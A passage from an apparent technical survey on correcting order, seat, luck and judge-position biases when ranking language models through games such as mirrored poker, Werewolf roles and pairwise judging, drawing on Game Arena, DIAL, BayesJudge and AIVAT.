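Poker stands out partly because the players had only five big blinds each (the big blind is the larger forced bet), so many games ended after a single hand. The published interval for poker narrows from 6.2 percentage points to 3.5, but the variances imply about 4.2. In nearly every game, the seed also mattered more when the players were better, because they wasted fewer good hands. Mirroring should therefore become more useful as models improve.

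### Mirrored poker with memory

Game Arena mirrors its poker deals. For each pair of models, the organisers prepared 10,000 deals in 100 sequences of 100, and the models played each sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. This comes to 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 across all ten models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues know of no earlier language-model poker benchmark that did this.

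A model must play the second copy of a sequence without any record of the first, which would reveal its opponent's cards. Duplicate bridge gives the same deal to different people because players would remember the cards. With language models, the harness can leave the first copy out of the prompt.

Within a sequence, however, the harness sends the full history of earlier hands, including both players' cards, so that models can learn how their opponent plays. The histories in the two copies can therefore diverge. If a model gets caught bluffing on the third hand in one copy and gets away with it in the other, its opponent will have a different history in each copy by the fourth hand and may play identical cards differently. By the sixtieth hand, the models may have inferred quite different things about each other's play, even though the deal is the same in both copies.

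The effect on precision depends on the correlation ρ between a player's results in the two copies. For win-or-lose games between equal players, the variance per pair is

0.50 × (1 + ρ)

In the example with 90% and 10% deals, the correlation ρ is −0.64. If diverging play halved it to −0.32, the variance would rise from 0.18 to 0.34. If the correlation disappeared, the variance would return to 0.50, and mirroring would no longer reduce the number of games needed, though it would still balance the seats.

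Mirroring also helps less in long matches, because good and bad cards partly even out over 100 hands. A sequence that long seldom favours one seat by 90% to 10%. If it favours one seat by 55% to 45%, mirroring lowers the variance only from 0.50 to 0.495. Game Arena limits the effect of any single hand by resetting both players' chips for each hand and counting chips instead of match wins. Even so, after 180,000 hands per model, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 40 to 54 big blinds won per 100 hands.

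With more than two players, a full rotation plays each deal once per seat. Eight players therefore need eight games per deal, so a fixed budget covers far fewer deals.

### Adding an order term to the ratings

If a schedule was uneven, the ratings can still account for it. The method is to add one number to the Bradley–Terry model for the value of moving first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace this term to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The log-odds that model *i* beats model *j* become

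*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*) + *b* if *i* moves first

*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*) − *b* if *i* moves second

Here *s* is skill and *b* is the order effect. A program finds the values that make the actual results most likely, as in an ordinary logistic regression. With one pair of models, the arithmetic fits on a line. If a model wins 65% of its games moving first and 45% moving second, the log-odds are 0.62 and −0.20, so

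skill lead = (0.62 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.21

order effect = (0.62 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.41

The skill lead equals about 36 Elo points and the order effect about 71. Between equal players, an order effect of 0.41 means the first mover wins 60% of the time.

On a balanced schedule, correcting for move order makes little difference to the rating. The model would win 55% of its games overall, and a rating that ignored order would put it about 35 Elo points ahead. If it moved first in 80 games out of 100, it would win 61% and appear 78 points ahead. Including a term for move order reduces that estimate to 36 points.

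This repair reduces precision. With an 80–20 split, fitting the model takes about 50% more games than with an even split to achieve the same margin of error. Even after 100 games in each order, the margin is wide: the skill lead is 0.21 ± 0.28, which is compatible with no lead.

The schedule must also make it possible to separate the effect of order from skill. If A and C always move first and B and D always move second, no amount of data can show whether A and C are stronger or just benefit from moving first. Having a pair play in both orders solves this, but Cai and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. Suppose A starts against B, B against C, and C against A. Adding the first player's log-odds of winning in the three pairings cancels every skill and leaves 3*b*, where *b* is the effect of moving first.

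### When each model has its own order effect

The order term gives every model the same bonus, although Gemini 2 Flash and Qwen-Max seemed to respond to move order in opposite directions. The separate bonuses *g*(*i*) introduced earlier allow for this difference, where *s*(*i*) is again model *i*'s skill when moving second. Results from one pair of models aren't enough to determine these bonuses. In the example, model A's win rates of 65% and 45% against model B fit all of the following explanations equally well.

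| A's lead in skill | A's bonus | B's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.82 |

The data determine only the sum of the two bonuses, 0.82. All three rows give A the same lead in a balanced tournament, but which model is better when moving second depends on the row.

A third model settles the matter if every pair plays in both orders. Each pair then reveals the sum of its two bonuses, and

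*g*(A) = ½ × [(*g*(A) + *g*(B)) + (*g*(A) + *g*(C)) − (*g*(B) + *g*(C))]

The three models' games give six win rates for five unknowns, namely three bonuses and two gaps in skill. The extra win rate makes it possible to test whether skill and a personal bonus fully explain the results. If they do, the first mover's log-odds of winning when A starts against B, B against C and C against A must add up to the same total as when B starts against A, C against B and A against C.

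Estimating a separate bonus for each model takes much more data than estimating one shared order effect. With 100 games for each pair in each order, and fairly even contests, the margin of error on one model's bonus is about ±0.48, or 83 Elo points. The margin on a shared order effect is ±0.16, so estimating a single bonus equally precisely takes nine times as many games. Adding models narrows the margin on each bonus because each model then plays more opponents.

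### Estimating a judge's position bias

The order term also works for judges if the answer listed first is treated like the player that moves first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines this term with a model of human disagreement. It uses labels from human raters, who may choose answer A, answer B or a tie, and verdicts from language-model judges that see each pair of answers in both orders. It then estimates a preference and a tie tendency for each pair, a table of typical mistakes for each human rater, and a position bias β for each judge.

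In this model, the log-odds that a judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does, where θ is the preference for A and β is the bias toward the first answer. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives 4β. Data from only one order can't separate θ from β. The method also needs human labels that allow ties, because forced choices don't show whether raters prefer one answer or are picking between two they consider equal.

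Zhang, Meng and their co-authors estimated β for three judges on pairs of summaries. All three judges favoured the second summary. The last column converts β into the share of decided verdicts that the second of two equally good summaries would win.

| Judge | β | Second answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

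The raw verdicts support the last estimate. Among the 908 pairs on which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, it picked the second answer both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one pair. These three biases are all in the same direction, whereas the paper's suggestion to combine judges relies on opposing biases cancelling.

On simulated data, *BayesJudge* estimated a position bias of 0.01 for a judge built to have none and 1.40 for a judge built to favour the first answer. The full model assigned about 1.7 times as much probability per item to new verdicts as a version that assumed no position bias. These results are encouraging, but the simulation followed the method's own assumptions.

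Results on human labels are more mixed. Adding the judges' verdicts to the human labels raised accuracy in predicting a held-out expert from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for a held-out crowdworker from 68.9% to 42.3%. Correcting for position still leaves open which people's preferences the judges should match. On MT-Bench, the method predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method. That is a small difference, probably 87 versus 82 correct out of 122.

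Both methods assume that a judge's bias is the same for every pair of answers. Cai and colleagues designed DIAL for ranking models when human labels are scarce. It has three stages:

1. For each judge, it fits a Bradley–Terry model with that judge's own scores for the candidates and its own order effect.
2. It extracts the ranking that the judges have in common.
3. It uses a limited number of human comparisons to set the scale of that ranking and, if the two conflict, to move it towards the human verdicts.

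Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of the first answer, but it also distorts the distances between models. For example, if a judge has an order effect of 2 log-odds units and three models are spaced one unit apart, each neighbouring pair appears 0.45 apart after averaging and the outer pair 1.05. Two steps of 0.45 make only 0.90, so no set of skill scores fits all three gaps. The better answer still wins more often, so the distortion matters more for the size of a lead than for who is ahead.

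To test on real data, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair shown in both orders. The order effects varied in size and direction. The researchers then discarded 95% of the verdicts in one order for the five most order-sensitive judges. Ratings that ignored order and pooled the judges predicted human preferences much worse, while DIAL's ratings stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time also made little difference to DIAL.

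In simulations designed so that the judges agreed with humans, DIAL reached a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking using 200 or fewer human comparisons, while human comparisons alone reached 0.75. DIAL's correlation fell to 0.93 when the simulated bias varied between pairs. On real data, the judges' overall ranking didn't fit human preferences on non-English prompts, a mismatch that correcting for presentation order can't fix. DIAL also drops ties, although declaring more ties in one presentation order is also a position bias.

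### Ratings for each role

Roles need a different correction. The obvious one is to calculate each model's win rate in each role and average them with fixed weights, so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often it drew each role. But the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as a villager and 40% as a Werewolf, while model B wins 55% and 48%. If both sides count equally, B leads by 1.5 percentage points. If the sides are weighted by their number of seats, with six of the eight going to the village, A leads by 1.75 points.

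Game Arena derives the weights from an imaginary contest with three participants. Two each pick a model and try to outscore each other in a role picked by the third, who earns more when the two models' win rates are further apart. The third participant therefore favors the roles that best distinguish the models. The method discounts gaps that rest on noisy win rates. Among the contest's equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the participants' choices most widely. A model's rating is its average margin across the opponents and roles in that equilibrium.

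The resulting ratings range from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini. The breakdown by role is more informative than the total. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning do worse as the Seer, who secretly learns other players' roles and must use that knowledge without becoming a target. The drawback is that the weights depend on which models take part.

Teammates still affect these ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of models as partners, but the results were too close to separate them. They suggest that missing data may be part of the reason, because 48% of the comparisons between pairs were empty. However, 336 of the 368 empty entries are for two pairs that share a model, which by definition can't beat each other. In a second analysis, they measured how much a team's win rate changed when one model replaced another,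 and found that bringing in Gemini 3 Pro Preview always raised it.

### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Mirroring gives both players the same luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates each player's luck and subtracts it from their result. Before a card is dealt, the method averages the estimated value of the player's position over all the cards that could come. After the deal, it subtracts the estimated value of the new position from that average and adds the difference to the result. If a player is dealt a hand worth 3 chips more than average and wins 5, the corrected result is 2.

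The corrections average zero, even with poor value estimates, because good and bad cards cancel in the long run. Poor estimates remove less noise, but they can't favour either player.

AIVAT also corrects for luck in a player's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, and averages over all the hands that player might have held. The experiments treated seat assignment as an opening coin toss, so AIVAT corrected for that too. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it cut the standard deviation of a hand's result by 68%, from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so a comparison needs about a tenth as many hands.

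For that, AIVAT needs the full strategy of at least one player, meaning the probability of each action with every hand the player might hold. A poker program can supply these probabilities, but a language model that reasons before it acts would have to be run many times at every decision to estimate them. AIVAT therefore suits matches between a language model and a program. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses it to score models against the poker program GTOWizard. GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand with an ordinary prompt and 57 ± 21 with one that included expert guidance.

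When two language models play each other, an organiser can still use an older method that corrects only for luck in the cards. In tests by Burch and colleagues, this method cut the standard deviation by 18%, so a match needs about a third fewer hands to reach the same precision.

### Matching the control to the bias

The table includes the controls for debates and judges from earlier sections. *n* is the number of players.

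| Source of distortion | Control | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options or names in a prompt | Shuffle the list, or average over rotations | Order can still sway a single shuffled prompt | None for shuffling; one prompt per rotation |
| Preference for a label or player name | Reassign labels at random | Extra noise in single games | None |
| Better seat or turn | Rotate every model through every seat | Each model's own first-move bonus | At least *n* games per line-up |
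| Lucky cards | Mirrored games, or AIVAT if one strategy is known | Luck in the models' choices; diverging play | *n* games per deal, or a value estimate for every position |
| Uneven schedule in finished games | Order term in the Bradley–Terry model | Order effects that differ between models | Wider margins of error |
| First-move bonus of a single model | Separate order effects, with at least three models | Dependence on particular opponents | Nine times the games with three models |
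| Easier role or team | Role-specific ratings | Choice of weights; influence of teammates | Enough games in every role |
| Speaking order in sequential debate | Rotate the speakers, or make a strong late speaker less agreeable | Early answers still shape each debate | *n* debates per question, or knowing which agent is strong |
| Order of answers in simultaneous debate | Shuffle them, or put the most common one last (MADC) | MADC strengthens a shared mistake | Little |
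| Labels for one's own and a peer's answer | Delete the labels but keep both answers | Recognition of style | Lost information about expertise |
| Judge's position bias | Show both orders, then average or fit an order term | Bias that varies between pairs | Twice as many verdicts |
| Judge's preference for its own or related models | Exclude related judges, or balance the panel | Mistakes that judges share | Several judges per contest |
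| Players' preference for their own provider | At most one model per company in each game | Taste for a similar style from another company | As many companies as seats |
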